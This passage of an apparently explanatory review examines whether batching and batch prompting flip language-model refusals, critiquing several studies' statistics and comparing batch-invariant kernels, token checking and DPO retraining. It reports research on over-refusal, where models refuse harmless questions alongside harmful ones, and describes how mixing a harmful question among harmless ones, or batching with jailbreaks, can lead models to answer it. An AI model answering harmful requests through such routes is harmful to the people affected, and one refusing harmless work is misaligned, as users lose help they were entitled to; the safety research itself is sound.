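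The stated detection limit of 5.3 points was calculated as if each condition had all 1,284 replies. Each had only 321, which doubles the limit to about 11 points when the conditions are compared as separate groups. Pairing the replies would lower the limit, but how much depends on the number of flips, which the project did not publish for this test.

### The composition study

Banterhearts Research Lab's *Cross-Request Safety Leakage Under Continuous Batching* (Technical Report 143, 2026) reports the larger test, with 14,250 scored replies from the same three models, served by vLLM with continuous batching on a laptop GPU. In the main part, each model answered the 468 safety prompts alone and beside seven neighbours, with a separate run for each of four kinds of neighbour. The flips in the table are changes from the solo run, out of 1,404 pairs for each kind. The p-value is for a test of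 whether flips were equally likely in either direction.

| Seven neighbours | Change in average safety score | Harmful requests refused, of 660 | Unsafe flips | Safe flips | Exact p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (solo run) | – | 443 | – | – | – |
| Benign | −0.50 points | 441 | 8 | 1 | 0.039 |
| Jailbreaks | −0.64 points | 441 | 9 | 1 | 0.021 |
| Four benign, three jailbreaks | −0.78 points | 439 | 11 | 1 | 0.006 |
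| Prompts that draw refusals | −0.43 points | 441 | 8 | 3 | 0.227 |

The largest change in any one model was a drop of 1.06 percentage points in Llama 3.2 3B, which gave safe replies to 77.24% of prompts when they ran alone and 76.18% when they shared a batch with jailbreaks. The lab ran 21 paired tests, seven for each model. None was significant, even before correction for multiple tests, and the lowest p-value was 0.125.

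The column of harmful requests counts only AdvBench and the jailbreak prompts, using the lab's rates for each test set. The models refused 441 of these 660 requests when batched with benign requests and the same number when batched with jailbreaks. Some responses may have flipped in opposite directions and cancelled out, but an attacker who filled the batch with jailbreaks would not have reduced the total number of refusals. Most of the small fall in the average safety score in batches with jailbreaks came from BBQ and TruthfulQA, which the column leaves out.

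Capability answers were even more stable. When jailbreak prompts shared the batch, 1 of 1,455 capability answers changed, compared with 10 of 1,404 safety labels. The same three models showed a similar gap when batch size changed, and the difference in reply length could again explain much of it.

The lab also tested whether a model is more likely to refuse when it shares a batch with prompts that draw refusals. The two Llama models answered 120 jailbreak prompts alone, batched with benign prompts, and batched with prompts that draw refusals. Only 2 of 480 paired labels changed, both from refusal to compliance.

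### Position, timing and scheduling

The lab placed the target at random in one of eight positions in the batch and found no significant effect of position in any model. Llama 3.2 1B gave safe replies to 60.8% of prompts in the fourth position and 69.0% in the last, but different prompts occupied different positions, so some positions may have had harder prompts. That could also explain why the fourth position had the lowest rate in all three models, if the lab used the same random placement for each. Running every prompt in all eight positions would separate the effect of position from the difficulty of the prompts. The current test could miss a difference of several points.

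To study overlap in time, the lab sent the neighbours together with the target, or up to a second before or after it. Llama 3.2 1B refused 120 of 200 prompts when the neighbours started first or at the same time, and 121 when the target started first. Llama 3.2 3B refused between 147 and 150, with no trend. The lab estimated the overlap by assuming that each reply took three seconds. That is about right for the 3B model, but the 1B model's batched replies to safety prompts averaged less than one second. The overlap estimates for the 1B model are therefore unreliable, and so is the lab's test of whether overlap is related to refusal.

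Static and continuous batching gave the same label for 399 of 400 pairs in the two Llama models. The lab describes the matching results as byte-identical outputs, but it compared only labels.

### Did batching push answers in the unsafe direction?

The retracted first version of the report did not include the direction of the flips. In three of the four conditions, 89% to 92% of flips were unsafe. Kadadekar pools these three and reports that 28 of 31 flips (90%) were unsafe, with a 95% confidence interval from 75% to 97%. The pool leaves out the condition with the smallest share of unsafe flips, and across all four conditions 36 of 42 flips (86%) were unsafe.

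The pooled interval is too narrow because it treats flips in the three conditions as independent, although all three are compared with the same solo run. One unusual solo reply can therefore add an unsafe flip to each condition.

In the lab's direct comparisons between batched conditions, some prompts flipped more than once. For Llama 3.2 1B, eight pooled flips came from four prompts. Across the three models, the 31 flips came from between 15 and 19 combinations of model and prompt, two of which flipped in the safe direction. If each combination is counted once, between 13 of 15 and 17 of 19 flipped in the unsafe direction. That share is still high, but the lower end of the interval drops from 75% to between 62% and 69%.

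The same problem affects another argument in the report. None of the 12 changes in the average score (three models, four conditions) was positive, and Banterhearts Research Lab calculates that chance would rarely produce such a pattern. But each model's four changes are measured against the same solo run. If that run determines the sign of all four, the pattern is as likely as three coin tosses all landing heads, a one-in-eight chance.

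After seeing the data, the lab decided to also test direction separately for each condition. With four tests, the Holm correction requires the lowest p-value to be below 0.0125 and the next below 0.0167. The 11-to-1 result passes with a p-value of 0.006. The 9-to-1 result has a p-value of 0.021 and fails, although the lab writes that it passes.

Even after the repeated flips are removed, a split this uneven would be rare if flips were equally likely in both directions (p ≈ 0.007 or lower). But they may not be equally likely. About 74% of the solo replies were safe. Nobody has measured how near ties divide, but if they divided in the same proportion, 13 unsafe flips out of 15 would not be surprising.

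The lean toward unsafe flips also did not repeat in the fifteen-model study, where the same three models, on a different GPU, had 36 safe flips and 7 unsafe ones. The composition study is therefore weak evidence that batching generally makes models less safe. It is even weaker evidence that jailbreak neighbours in particular do so, because benign neighbours produced almost the same lean.

### How often did the intended batch form?

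The main weakness is that the lab confirmed the intended neighbours for only 2,466 of 11,151 observations (22.1%). The lab did not record which requests the server computed together at each step, so some targets may have run alone or beside only some of their neighbours.

Targets that ran alone would dilute any effect of the neighbours. The lab puts the smallest overall change it could detect at 4.7 points. If the neighbours affected only the confirmed 22.1%, the effect in those cases would have to be about 21 points (4.7 ÷ 0.221) for the study to detect it. Jailbreak neighbours could therefore cut refusals in those cases by 10 points and the study would probably miss it.

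This is too pessimistic in one respect, because the 4.7-point figure applies to two separate groups of prompts, and the study used paired prompts. Only 7 of 1,404 labels differed between the benign and jailbreak conditions, 4 in the unsafe direction and 3 in the safe. With so few differences, a paired test could detect a net change of roughly 0.5 points. Dividing by 0.221 converts this to about 2.4 points in the confirmed batches, so a 10-point effect there should have been visible.

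Two findings suggest that many unconfirmed targets also shared a batch with other requests, though neither shows that all seven intended neighbours were present. First, labels flipped in 0.64% to 0.85% of pairs, depending on the neighbours, which is close to the 0.63% for the same models in the fifteen-model study. The rate should have been far lower if nearly four-fifths of the targets had run alone. Second, average reply times on the same 953 prompts were 64%, 10% and 32% longer in the three models when the prompts were sent alongside jailbreaks than when they were sent alone.

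The 22.1% is also an average over the whole study. The 11,151 observations are all the replies outside the solo runs, including those from the timing experiment, in which the lab deliberately reduced the overlap. The lab does not give a separate figure for the main comparison. That figure could be lower than 22.1%, and it would be only 44% even if every confirmed observation were a batched safety reply from that comparison.

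### Neighbour length and scoring

Longer neighbours can change the target's rounding regardless of their content. Banterhearts Research Lab reports that the jailbreak neighbours averaged 85.8 tokens, 47% longer than the benign ones at 58.5. It warns that this length difference could hide or exaggerate an effect of content.

The listed lengths probably describe the targets, not their neighbours. The mixed neighbours are also listed as averaging 58.5 tokens, but four benign prompts and three jailbreaks of the stated lengths would average about 70. The number of prompts in each average also matches the number of targets. The jailbreak condition was the only batched one that included capability questions, which would raise its average if they are longer than the safety prompts. The neighbours' real lengths are therefore unknown, though a difference is still likely because jailbreaks are often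 long.

The sources also disagree about how the replies were scored. Kadadekar writes in his paper's appendix that a language model judged the composition study without seeing which neighbours were present, but in the limitations section he writes that the study relied on automated pattern matching. The lab's report lists a judge model among its settings but states several times that the lab did not run one, because judging every reply would have taken 8 to 20 hours. The lab most likely planned to use a judge and then left it out.

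The lab reports no human check of the 31 pooled flips. In the local study, human review found that 73% of flips were scoring errors. At that rate, only about 8 of the 31 would be real, and their direction could differ from that of the rest.

### Comparison with the prediction for dense models

Benign and jailbreak neighbours gave nearly the same average results, which fits the prediction that the neighbours' wording has no effect in a dense model. Some individual labels did change, however. When the lab compared the benign condition with each of the other three, 26 of 4,212 labels differed (0.62%), 14 in the unsafe direction and 12 in the safe. This rate is close to the 0.75% of labels that changed between the solo run and a batch.

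These 26 flips do not contradict the prediction, because the batches differed in more than wording. Neighbours with longer prompts or replies change how much the server computes at each step, and some batches may not have formed as intended. The study also lacks a needed control, a second run with the same benign neighbours. If about 0.6% of labels changed in that run too, the kind of neighbour would explain none of the 26 flips.

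The effect is much larger when a model can read the neighbouring text. *JevBench* (2026) tested models that answer several questions sent in one request. Nineteen of them passed every test of whether the other questions affect an answer, which is guaranteed when a model processes each question independently. OpenThai-SystemOne, which reads all the questions as one sequence (batch prompting), passed only 13% of the tests that reversed the order of the questions.

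### Mixture-of-experts models

The composition study did not test a mixture-of-experts model on a server that limits how many tokens each expert processes, which is where the wording of the other requests in the batch is most likely to matter. The closest test, in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, ran one prompt alone, among 8, 32 and 128 identical copies, and among 128 mixed prompts.

In the first set of runs, the dense model Qwen3-8B produced the same text in a batch of 128 copies of the prompt as in a batch of 128 mixed prompts, as predicted for dense models. Only the batch of eight changed the text, starting at token 58. The mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B produced four different texts across the five settings, with the earliest difference at token 13. Later repeats did not reproduce the count of four. The published results do not show whether this model's text differed between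 the 128 copies and the 128 mixed prompts, the comparison that would isolate the effect of batch composition.

The test used a single prompt and compared only wording, so it doesn't measure how often refusals change. Nobody appears to have published a direct test, which would take a mixture-of-experts model with a limit on each expert's capacity, replace the other requests in the batch with ones of equal length, and count the refusals that change.

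## Can batch-dependent flips be removed, and at what cost?

If a server added numbers in the same order for every batch, a dense model would produce the same logits for a given request each time, and batching could no longer flip a token. Several open-source projects now offer this option, but it slows the server. Methods with less overhead let the rounding vary and repair the flips afterwards, or train the model to have fewer near ties between tokens.

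### How a batch-invariant kernel works

A batch-invariant kernel splits each sum and adds the parts by the same rule, whatever the batch size. LMSYS describes such a rule for attention in the serving program SGLang. With a piece size of 2,048 tokens, a prompt of 6,000 tokens is always split into pieces of 2,048, 2,048 and 1,904.

The server must also avoid splitting a piece between passes. Suppose two 6,000-token prompts arrive together and the server can read 8,192 tokens in one pass. It would normally read all of the first prompt and 2,192 tokens of the second, splitting the second prompt's middle piece after 144 tokens. If the first prompt were shorter, the split would fall elsewhere and the order of addition would change. In deterministic mode, SGLang stops at the end of a piece and leaves the rest of the prompt for the next pass.

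Fixed rules slow the GPU because they stop it from splitting sums in whatever way keeps its cores busy. *LLM-42* reports a test in which Nvidia's standard matrix routine reached 527 trillion operations per second and Horace He's batch-invariant routine reached 194, which is 63% less. Part of the gap exists because He's routine did not use some newer hardware features, so better engineering could narrow it. Horace He's own figure for the slowdown in matrix multiplication is about 20%.

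The kernels make replies repeatable. In He's test, all 1,000 runs of the Feynman prompt gave the same reply with the kernels, compared with 80 different replies without them. The kernels would not make replies repeatable in a mixture-of-experts model that drops tokens when an expert is full, because those drops depend on the text of the other requests, not on rounding.

### The kernel test

Kadadekar used the kernel test to check whether batch-sensitive kernels had caused the flips in his local study. He took 55 cases in which a score had changed, each combining a prompt with a batch condition. Ten came from Llama 3.2 1B, 19 from Llama 3.2 3B and 26 from Qwen2.5-1.5B. He ran them on an H100, a data-centre GPU, using vLLM 0.19.1, once with the standard kernels and once with the batch-invariant setting.

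| | Standard kernels | Batch-invariant kernels |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 55 | 55 |
| Text changed | 25 | 0 |
| Label changed | 22 | 0 |

The comparison must be between solo and batched replies from the same GPU and kernels, although Kadadekar does not say so explicitly. Replies saved from the earlier GPU would be very unlikely to match word for word in all 55 cases.

This is strong evidence that the standard kernels caused the 22 flips. Some flips may share a prompt, but even if they came from only eight prompts, an exact test of eight against zero would give a p-value of 0.008. The result also counts against other explanations, such as a server fault that mixed up stored results between requests, because changing the order of addition would not fix such a fault.

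Some of the 22 apparent flips may be scoring errors rather than changes in refusal. In the local study, a person judged 73% of the apparent flips to be scoring errors, and Kadadekar does not report a manual check of these 22. Invariant kernels remove both real and false flips, because they make the replies identical and a fixed scoring program always gives identical replies the same label. The test therefore does not show how many of the 22 were real.

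All 22 flips were on safety questions, but so were most of the 55 cases. The local study had 44 safety candidates after the apostrophe correction, so the cases were probably 44 safety questions and 11 capability questions.

The other 33 cases did not flip on the H100, even with the standard kernels. A different GPU or software version can round differently and flip different near ties, so a list of fragile prompts from one machine may not apply to another.

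Only 15 of the 22 flips went in their original direction, which is consistent with chance (p = 0.13). With only two labels, a reversed flip means the model's solo reply had the opposite label on the H100. The seven reversals therefore support the earlier suggestion that changing the GPU can reverse the direction of flips by changing the baseline.

Kadadekar chose these cases because they had flipped before, so 22 out of 55 is not an estimate for ordinary prompts. He limits his conclusion to this version of vLLM on this GPU and says that other serving software, larger models, models split across several GPUs, and services that use sampling need their own tests.

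### What batch-invariant serving costs

Sources report the slowdown either as extra running time or as lost throughput (the amount of text generated per second). If a job takes a fraction x longer, throughput falls by a fraction x ÷ (1 + x). The table uses this formula to give each result both ways.

| Measurement | Extra time | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|
| He, first version for vLLM (26 to 55 seconds) | 112% | 53% |
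| He, with a better attention kernel (26 to 42 seconds) | 62% | 38% |
| LMSYS, SGLang with its two faster attention routines, average | 34% | 26% |
| *LLM-42*, tests of SGLang on eight workloads | 32–56% | 24–36% |

Banterhearts Research Lab writes that deterministic inference reduces throughput by about 34%, which it considers too much for most applications. The figure probably comes from an LMSYS post that Kadadekar's paper cites. The post reports an average slowdown of 34.35%, the mean of six increases in running time that range from 24.4% to 46.0%. The lab seems to have mistaken this extra time for lost throughput, which would be about 26%. However, the tests in *LLM-42* do show throughput losses of 34% on some workloads.

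The slowdown can be larger on a busy server, because requests queue when the server falls behind. In *LLM-42*'s tests with 12 requests arriving per second, the median request took 2.15 seconds in SGLang's normal mode and 4.64 seconds in its deterministic mode. At 18 requests per second, the times were 2.84 and 10.6 seconds. Deterministic mode also applies to the whole batch, so when one of 11 requests needed a repeatable answer, total output fell from 931 to about 415 tokens per second.

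These measurements date from September 2025 and January 2026, and newer versions may be faster. LMSYS was aiming for a slowdown below 20%. For vLLM, the closest available figure comes from He's modified version. vLLM's task list, *Batch Invariant Feature and Performance Optimization* (2025), includes further work on speed.

vLLM's batch-invariance setting now supports more hardware. An earlier version of its documentation page, *Batch Invariance*, listed Nvidia's H-series or B-series data-centre GPUs as a requirement, but the current version also covers older Nvidia GPUs and some AMD and Intel processors. The setting may not work equally well on all of them. A blog post, *Investigating Flaky `test_eagle_dp`*, describes a vLLM test that should produce identical outputs with the setting on. The test failed intermittently on Nvidia's L4 GPU but passed on other hardware. This is a reason for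 anyone who relies on the setting to repeat a comparison like Kadadekar's on their own machines.

Running the model in float32 is a simpler option, though Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty report that it takes roughly twice the memory and computation. They saw no flips in float32, but batching still shifted logit gaps by tiny amounts. Flips are therefore very rare in float32 but still possible.

### Checking the tokens afterwards

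The method in *LLM-42*, from researchers at Microsoft and the University of Washington, keeps the fast kernels and checks their output:

1. The server generates a run of tokens in the usual way, typically 32 to 64, but does not yet send them to the user.
2. It feeds those tokens back through the same model in a block of fixed size. Because the size never changes, neither does the order of addition.
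3. If the model chooses the same tokens again, the server releases them.
4. If a token differs, the server keeps everything before it, substitutes the token from the check, discards the rest and continues from there.

The server also replaces its stored intermediate results with those from the check, so that rounding differences do not carry over into later tokens.

Checking tokens is more efficient than generating them because the model can process a whole block at once. Larger blocks make better use of the GPU, but a mismatch then wastes more work. Recomputed tokens added 6.8% to the work with blocks of 32 tokens and 46.4% with blocks of 256. The researchers therefore check short blocks from several requests together.

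The method's main advantage is that it checks only requests marked as needing a repeatable answer. In the example with 11 requests, it produced 911 tokens per second, close to the 931 in normal mode. When every request needed checking, it was still faster than SGLang's deterministic mode on seven of eight workloads and 6% slower on the other.

With MarginGate, Chu and colleagues reduce the number of checks by rechecking a step only when its logit gap is below a threshold. They chose the smallest tested threshold at which every batched reply to a set of maths problems matched the reference. The table gives results at a batch size of 8, with extra time measured against ordinary bfloat16 generation.

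| Model | Gap threshold | Steps checked | Extra time | Extra time if every step is checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1 | 4.90% | 9.3% | 69.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | 18.56% | 29.0% | 64.6% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 4 | 15.05% | 23.9% | 47.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8 | 29.15% | 49.8% | 50.7% |
| Qwen 7B trained on DeepSeek-R1 output | 16 | 49.50% | 84.5% | 72.0% |

Compared with checking every step, MarginGate saves a lot of time for three of the models and almost none for Qwen2.5 7B. For the model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, it is slower than checking every step. MarginGate's prototype has to restart generation after each repair because current serving programs do not let it overwrite a single stored result. The extra time also rises with batch size, and for Llama 3.1 8B it reached 73.6% at a batch size of 64, compared with 106.5% for checking every step.

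Nearly all the checks find nothing wrong. If the researchers knew in advance where flips would occur, one repair per reply would be enough for Llama 3.1 8B. A better predictor of flips than the logit gap could therefore greatly reduce the computation the method needs.

MarginGate also gives a weaker assurance than a batch-invariant kernel, because it misses flips that occur when the gap is above the threshold. The published percentages of matching replies are all consistent with a sample of 120. If that was the sample size, up to 2.5% of replies could still differ despite a perfect score, at 95% confidence. Chu and colleagues applied the thresholds to three other prompt sets, but their table for them gives only the overhead, not the share of replies that matched. None of the sets was designed to test refusals.

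### Training the model to have fewer near ties

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty tried to change the model instead of the server. During fine-tuning (further training on a chosen set of examples), they added a penalty for small logit gaps:

training loss = usual loss + λ × max(0, m − g)

Here g is the logit gap, m is the target gap and λ is the penalty's weight. The penalty is zero when the gap is wider than m. The target m was set to twice the 99.9th percentile, across steps, of the shift in the gap caused by batching.

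The main test compared versions of a half-billion-parameter Qwen model fine-tuned on school maths problems with and without the penalty. The penalty adds no time to running the trained model.

| | Ordinary fine-tuning | With the gap penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Steps that flipped | 197 | 128 |
| Answers that differed between batch sizes | 53.8% | 38.1% |
| Correct answers | 35.94% | 33.06% |
| Median gap at the remaining flips | 0.125 | 0.125 |

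The penalty removed about a third of the flips, but accuracy fell by 2.9 percentage points. More than a third of the answers still depended on the batch. The remaining flips occurred at about the same gaps as before, because training does not change how much the hardware rounds. A checking method like MarginGate would therefore need about the same threshold after this training.

The benefit did not carry over to other material. When the maths-trained model wrote programs, its outputs differed between batch sizes slightly more often than without the penalty. In a separate test of six models, two did not benefit as predicted, and the researchers' rule for identifying such models later failed. The researchers trained no model much larger than half a billion parameters and did not test refusals.

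An earlier version of the penalty was meant to widen the correct token's lead over its nearest rival. When the correct token ranked third or lower, training raised its score towards that of the top token and created new near ties. The version that worked widens the lead of whichever token the model already ranks first. If a model is slightly more likely to answer a harmful request than to refuse it, this penalty alone would make it even more likely to answer.

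### Repeatable answers can still be unsafe

Batch-invariant kernels have the same limitation. In the invented opening example, the refusal scored slightly higher than the answer when the request ran alone, and slightly lower in a batch. An invariant kernel always adds in the same order, but that order isn't chosen to favour the refusal. If it puts the answer ahead, the model answers the harmful request every time, whatever the batch, and anyone who finds such a prompt can use it reliably.

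Invariance should not be expected to reduce the total number of harmful answers. In the earlier example of 1,000 harmful requests, fixing the order of addition would prevent the 14 flips but leave the number of refusals at about 700.

Results from testing one request at a time also apply to a busy server if both use the same invariant setup. Results from the standard kernels do not carry over, because switching kernels changes the rounding and can flip a near tie. *LLM-42* has an option to check only some requests. If a safety audit uses the check but ordinary users' requests do not, users can still get replies that did not appear in the audit.

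Services that sample also need to control the randomness. LMSYS describes a sampling method that always gives the same reply for the same request and seed, even at temperatures above zero. If the seed varies, a model that refuses a request in 90% of runs will still answer it in the other 10%, even if the arithmetic is exact. Making the refusal more reliable requires changing the model, its instructions or the filters around it.

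## What happens to refusals when several questions share one prompt?

Batch-invariant kernels cannot make batch prompting safe because they remove only rounding differences. When several questions share a prompt, the model's input for each answer still includes the other questions and any answers it has already generated.

Batch prompting can save many tokens. If the instructions and worked examples take up 1,000 tokens and each question takes 100, ten separate prompts contain 11,000 tokens, while one prompt with all ten questions contains 2,000. *Batch Prompting* (Cheng et al., 2023) reports that three or four questions per prompt often worked well, but that accuracy fell as more were added. It suggests that mistakes in early answers may have spread to later ones.

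Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Judged in Company*, measured the effects of both kinds of batching on the same material. Five models of 4 to 9 billion parameters judged whether online comments were harmful and whether students' short answers were correct, with 25 items in each prompt. When the researchers regrouped the items at random, 11% to 22% of the decisions changed, depending on the model and task. When they kept the prompts the same but ran them one at a time instead of together on the GPU, rounding differences changed only 0.5% to 2.1% of the decisions.

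### Three ways to respond to a mixed prompt

Kim and colleagues distinguish three responses to a prompt that contains one harmful question and several harmless ones:

| Response | Harmful question | Harmless questions | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full refusal | refused | refused | over-refusal |
| Selective refusal | refused | answered | none |
| Full compliance | answered | answered | unsafe answer |

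Stronger safety training can make over-refusal more common, according to *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026). If a model refuses a whole prompt because one question in it is harmful, it also leaves the harmless questions unanswered, even a simple sum that doesn't resemble anything harmful.

A test that counts only unsafe answers gives full refusal and selective refusal the same perfect score. A fair test needs two rates:

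- unsafe-answer rate = harmful questions answered ÷ all harmful questions
- over-refusal rate = harmless questions refused ÷ all harmless questions

Suppose a model receives 100 prompts, each containing one harmful question and four harmless ones. It refuses everything in 70 prompts, refuses only the harmful question in 20, and answers everything in 10. It therefore answers 10% of the harmful questions (its unsafe-answer rate) and refuses 70% of the harmless ones (its over-refusal rate).

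*RefusalBench* (2025) tested whether models refuse questions when the supplied documents are flawed. GPT-4o missed only 4.3% of the refusals it should have made, but it refused more than 60% of the questions it could have answered.

### Why refusals weaken

In August 2026, Kim and colleagues at KAIST, a South Korean university, reported that open and commercial models often answered harmful questions mixed in with harmless ones, even though they had refused the same questions when each was asked alone. They also found that the harmful question's position in the prompt affected whether the models answered it.

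Their prompts also included wording that discouraged refusal. That wording alone does not explain the result, because it produced unsafe answers only 1% to 3% of the time when the harmful question was the only one in the prompt. But the researchers do not report results for several questions with neutral wording, so the failure may be less common in ordinary batch prompts.

One proposed explanation concerns training, where developers can use reward models to score replies according to human preferences. Kim and colleagues had four public reward models score the three responses. As the number of harmless questions grew, selective refusal's lead over full compliance shrank, and full refusal eventually scored below full compliance.

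It is partly reasonable that full refusal scores lower as questions are added, since each added question is another harmless one left unanswered. Selective refusal's shrinking lead over answering everything is more worrying, because those two replies differ only in how they treat the harmful question. Simple averaging could shrink the lead this way. If each good answer scored +1, each bad one scored −1, and the reward were the average over n answers, selective refusal would lead by 2/n, which is 1 with two questions and 0.2 with ten. Real reward models don't calculate such an average, but the harmful question may similarly affect their scores less as more questions are added.

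The reward models might also have scored these prompts poorly because the format was unfamiliar. Kim and colleagues argue against this explanation because the margin still varied with the amount and placement of harmful content when the format stayed the same. But their evidence is indirect, because the public reward models are stand-ins for those that developers used. It is also correlational, because they did not change a reward model and train a new language model with it.

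The other explanation is that added harmless questions weaken the refusal signal in the model's activations. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi and colleagues identified a pattern of activations associated with refusal, known as the refusal direction. Adding it made a model refuse harmless requests, including one for three physical benefits of yoga, which is causal evidence that the direction can produce refusals. Kim and colleagues found that the activations at the end of a prompt matched this direction less closely as they added harmless questions. They did not restore the signal during a reply to see whether the refusals returned, so this finding is correlational too.

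To find out where the signal weakened, they trained two probes, which are simple classifiers, on Llama-3.1-8B's activations to estimate the probability that a request is harmful. At the end of the harmful question, the estimate was 0.91. At the end of the whole prompt, where the reply begins, it was 0.85 for the shortest mixed prompts and 0.17 for the longest.

A model can represent harm without refusing. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal in the model's activations, and in one task, pushing the activations along the two directions had opposite effects on the reply. Kim and colleagues measured attention, which controls how much the model draws on each earlier token. Attention to the harmful question was higher in the unsafe replies than in the safe ones, which also counts against the idea that the model overlooks that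 question.

The low reading at the end of the prompt may also be less of a fault than it seems. Most of the text is harmless, and a model doesn't need a strong signal to refuse everything if it is about to refuse only one question. It would be more useful to measure just before the answer to the harmful question, where the model either refuses or complies.

Xie and Alanwar measured how earlier text in a batch affects a model's judgements. They stopped the model just before its verdict on one item, edited the earlier text and checked how the verdict changed. Replacing the model's earlier verdicts with those from another batch changed 7% to 23% of decisions, and replacing the other items' texts changed 9% to 26%. Both the neighbouring items and the model's own earlier output therefore affect a verdict. Making the same edits to replies to mixed prompts could show whether the neighbouring questions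 or the model's earlier answers weaken refusals.

### Training on mixed prompts

Kim and colleagues also tried to fix the problem in Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, by training them on 500 examples. Each example combined a harmful question with harmless ones, and the harmful question's position varied.

They compared two methods. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate a safe reply. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) gives it a safe reply, s, and an unsafe one, u, and minimises:

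loss = −log σ(β × [log(p(s) ÷ p₀(s)) − log(p(u) ÷ p₀(u))])

p is the probability that the model assigns to a reply during training, p₀ is the probability before training, β is a constant, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the safe reply gains probability relative to the unsafe one, so DPO directly trains the margin between them, while supervised fine-tuning only makes the safe reply more likely.

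The table shows what share of the harmful questions in mixed prompts received an unsafe answer, averaged over positions. JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT are sets of harmful questions.

| Model | Test | Before | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | JailbreakBench | 41.3% | 23.8% | 0.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | StrongREJECT | 49.2% | 29.8% | 0.6% |
| Phi-4 | JailbreakBench | 28.3% | 10.0% | 0.3% |
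| Phi-4 | StrongREJECT | 34.5% | 9.9% | 0.3% |

The test used different harmful questions and a different kind of harmless question from the training examples, so the models had learned more than the examples themselves.

Kim and colleagues conclude that the models had lacked a clear preference for the safe reply as well as experience with the format. The results fit this explanation but don't prove it, because DPO also gave the models examples of unsafe replies to avoid, which could help regardless of what caused the original failure.

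After DPO, unsafe answers to mixed prompts almost disappeared, but the refusal signal at the end of the prompt rose only from 0.147 to 0.404. This was still closer to the level for a single harmless prompt (0) than for a single harmful one (1). The strength of this signal is therefore a poor guide to whether the model will refuse the harmful question.

Results from other studies conflict on whether preference training is generally better. Dai and Patel (2026), in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, compared versions of a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model from successive stages of training. After supervised fine-tuning, worked examples of harmless help made the model more likely to answer harmful requests, but after DPO they no longer did. But *MOSAIC* (2026), which trained models to refuse selected categories of request, found that ORPO, another preference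 method, did worse than supervised fine-tuning and caused substantial over-refusal.

### Did the repaired models stay useful?

Kim and colleagues checked usefulness with GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after DPO.

| Model | One question per prompt | Several questions per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.3% → 81.7% | 76.4% → 78.7% |
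| Phi-4 | 94.9% → 94.5% | 94.3% → 92.5% |

The maths scores change little, so the models did not learn to refuse every prompt with several questions. Kim and colleagues also say that the models refuse selectively, but the maths test cannot show this because it contains no harmful questions. A model that completely refused every prompt that mixed harmful and harmless questions would also have a near-zero rate of unsafe answers and normal maths scores. The researchers do not report how often the models refused only the harmful question, so the improvement could include a lot of over-refusal.

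The paper also doesn't report a test on harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, or a usefulness check for the supervised models. It leaves testing with prompts designed to get around the new training for future work. The retraining didn't include any of the commercial models.

A count of refusals can also include replies that attempt an answer. Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026), in *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, studied questions that a model cannot answer from the given image. Further training made models decline more often, but some replies contained both a refusal and an attempt to answer. A phrase-matching detector like Kadadekar's would probably count these replies as refusals.

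### Moving instructions and worked examples

Order can affect refusals even when a prompt contains only one question. Suresh and colleagues placed each instruction either before or after a question about an image. One instruction told the model to refuse if the image did not provide enough evidence. Another told it to refuse unsafe requests and answer harmless ones normally. All the questions were harmless, and a language model labelled the replies.

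The table shows what happened when the instruction moved from before the question to after it. The last two columns are derived from the flip rate and the net change.

| Model | Instruction | Net change in refusals | Flip rate | Towards refusal | Towards answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-2B | evidence | −7.6 points | 17.6% | 5% | 13% |
| InternVL3-8B | evidence | −8.1 points | 13.7% | 3% | 11% |
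| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | evidence | +14.9 points | 23.6% | 19% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | safety | −0.8 points | 14.8% | 7% | 8% |

Placing the evidence instruction last made both InternVL models refuse less and the Qwen model refuse more, so no single position is best for all models. With the safety instruction, Qwen's overall refusal rate barely changed, but about one reply in seven switched between refusing and answering. Some of these switches may be labelling errors.

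Dai and Patel found that the order of worked examples also matters, with later examples having more influence on whether a model answered a harmful request. Harmless examples made two of the four main models less likely to answer harmful requests, made a third slightly more likely to, and had no clear effect on the fourth. Zinjad, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2026) found in *Can Typos Cause Harm?* that typos and paraphrases, which have nothing to do with order, can also flip replies in both directions.

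### Shuffling the questions and voting

Lin, Diesendruck and colleagues (2024), in *BatchPrompt*, tried to average out the effect of question order. Their method works as follows:

1. Put the questions in one prompt and record the model's answers.
2. Shuffle the questions and ask again, usually for an odd number of rounds in total.
3. For each question, take the most common answer.

To save tokens, they also asked the model whether it was confident in each answer. They dropped a question from the prompt once the model had confidently given the same answer twice in a row. About 80% of questions needed no more than two rounds.

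On a set of 320 yes/no questions, GPT-4 scored 90.6% with one question per prompt. With 64 questions per prompt, it scored 72.8% after one round and 86.3% after nine rounds of voting. With 32 questions per prompt, up to five rounds and early stopping, it scored 90.9%, which is one more correct answer than with separate prompts, and used 27.4% of the input tokens.

Lin and colleagues removed toxic content before testing, so their results don't show how models respond to harmful requests. Voting also strengthens whichever response is already more common. If a model answers a harmful question in 40% of orders, a vote over five independent orders lowers this to 32%, but the same vote raises a rate of 60% to 68%. Early stopping has a similar weakness, because two confident unsafe answers would end the vote.

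Shuffling also leaves the same questions in the prompt. In Xie and Alanwar's tests, voting over nine orders still left 52% to 60% of the verdict flips between two random groupings. When the items were regrouped as well, the majority verdict over 15 random groupings still differed from the verdict the models gave to a single item in 8.4% to 17.8% of cases, although the single-item verdict was not always more accurate.

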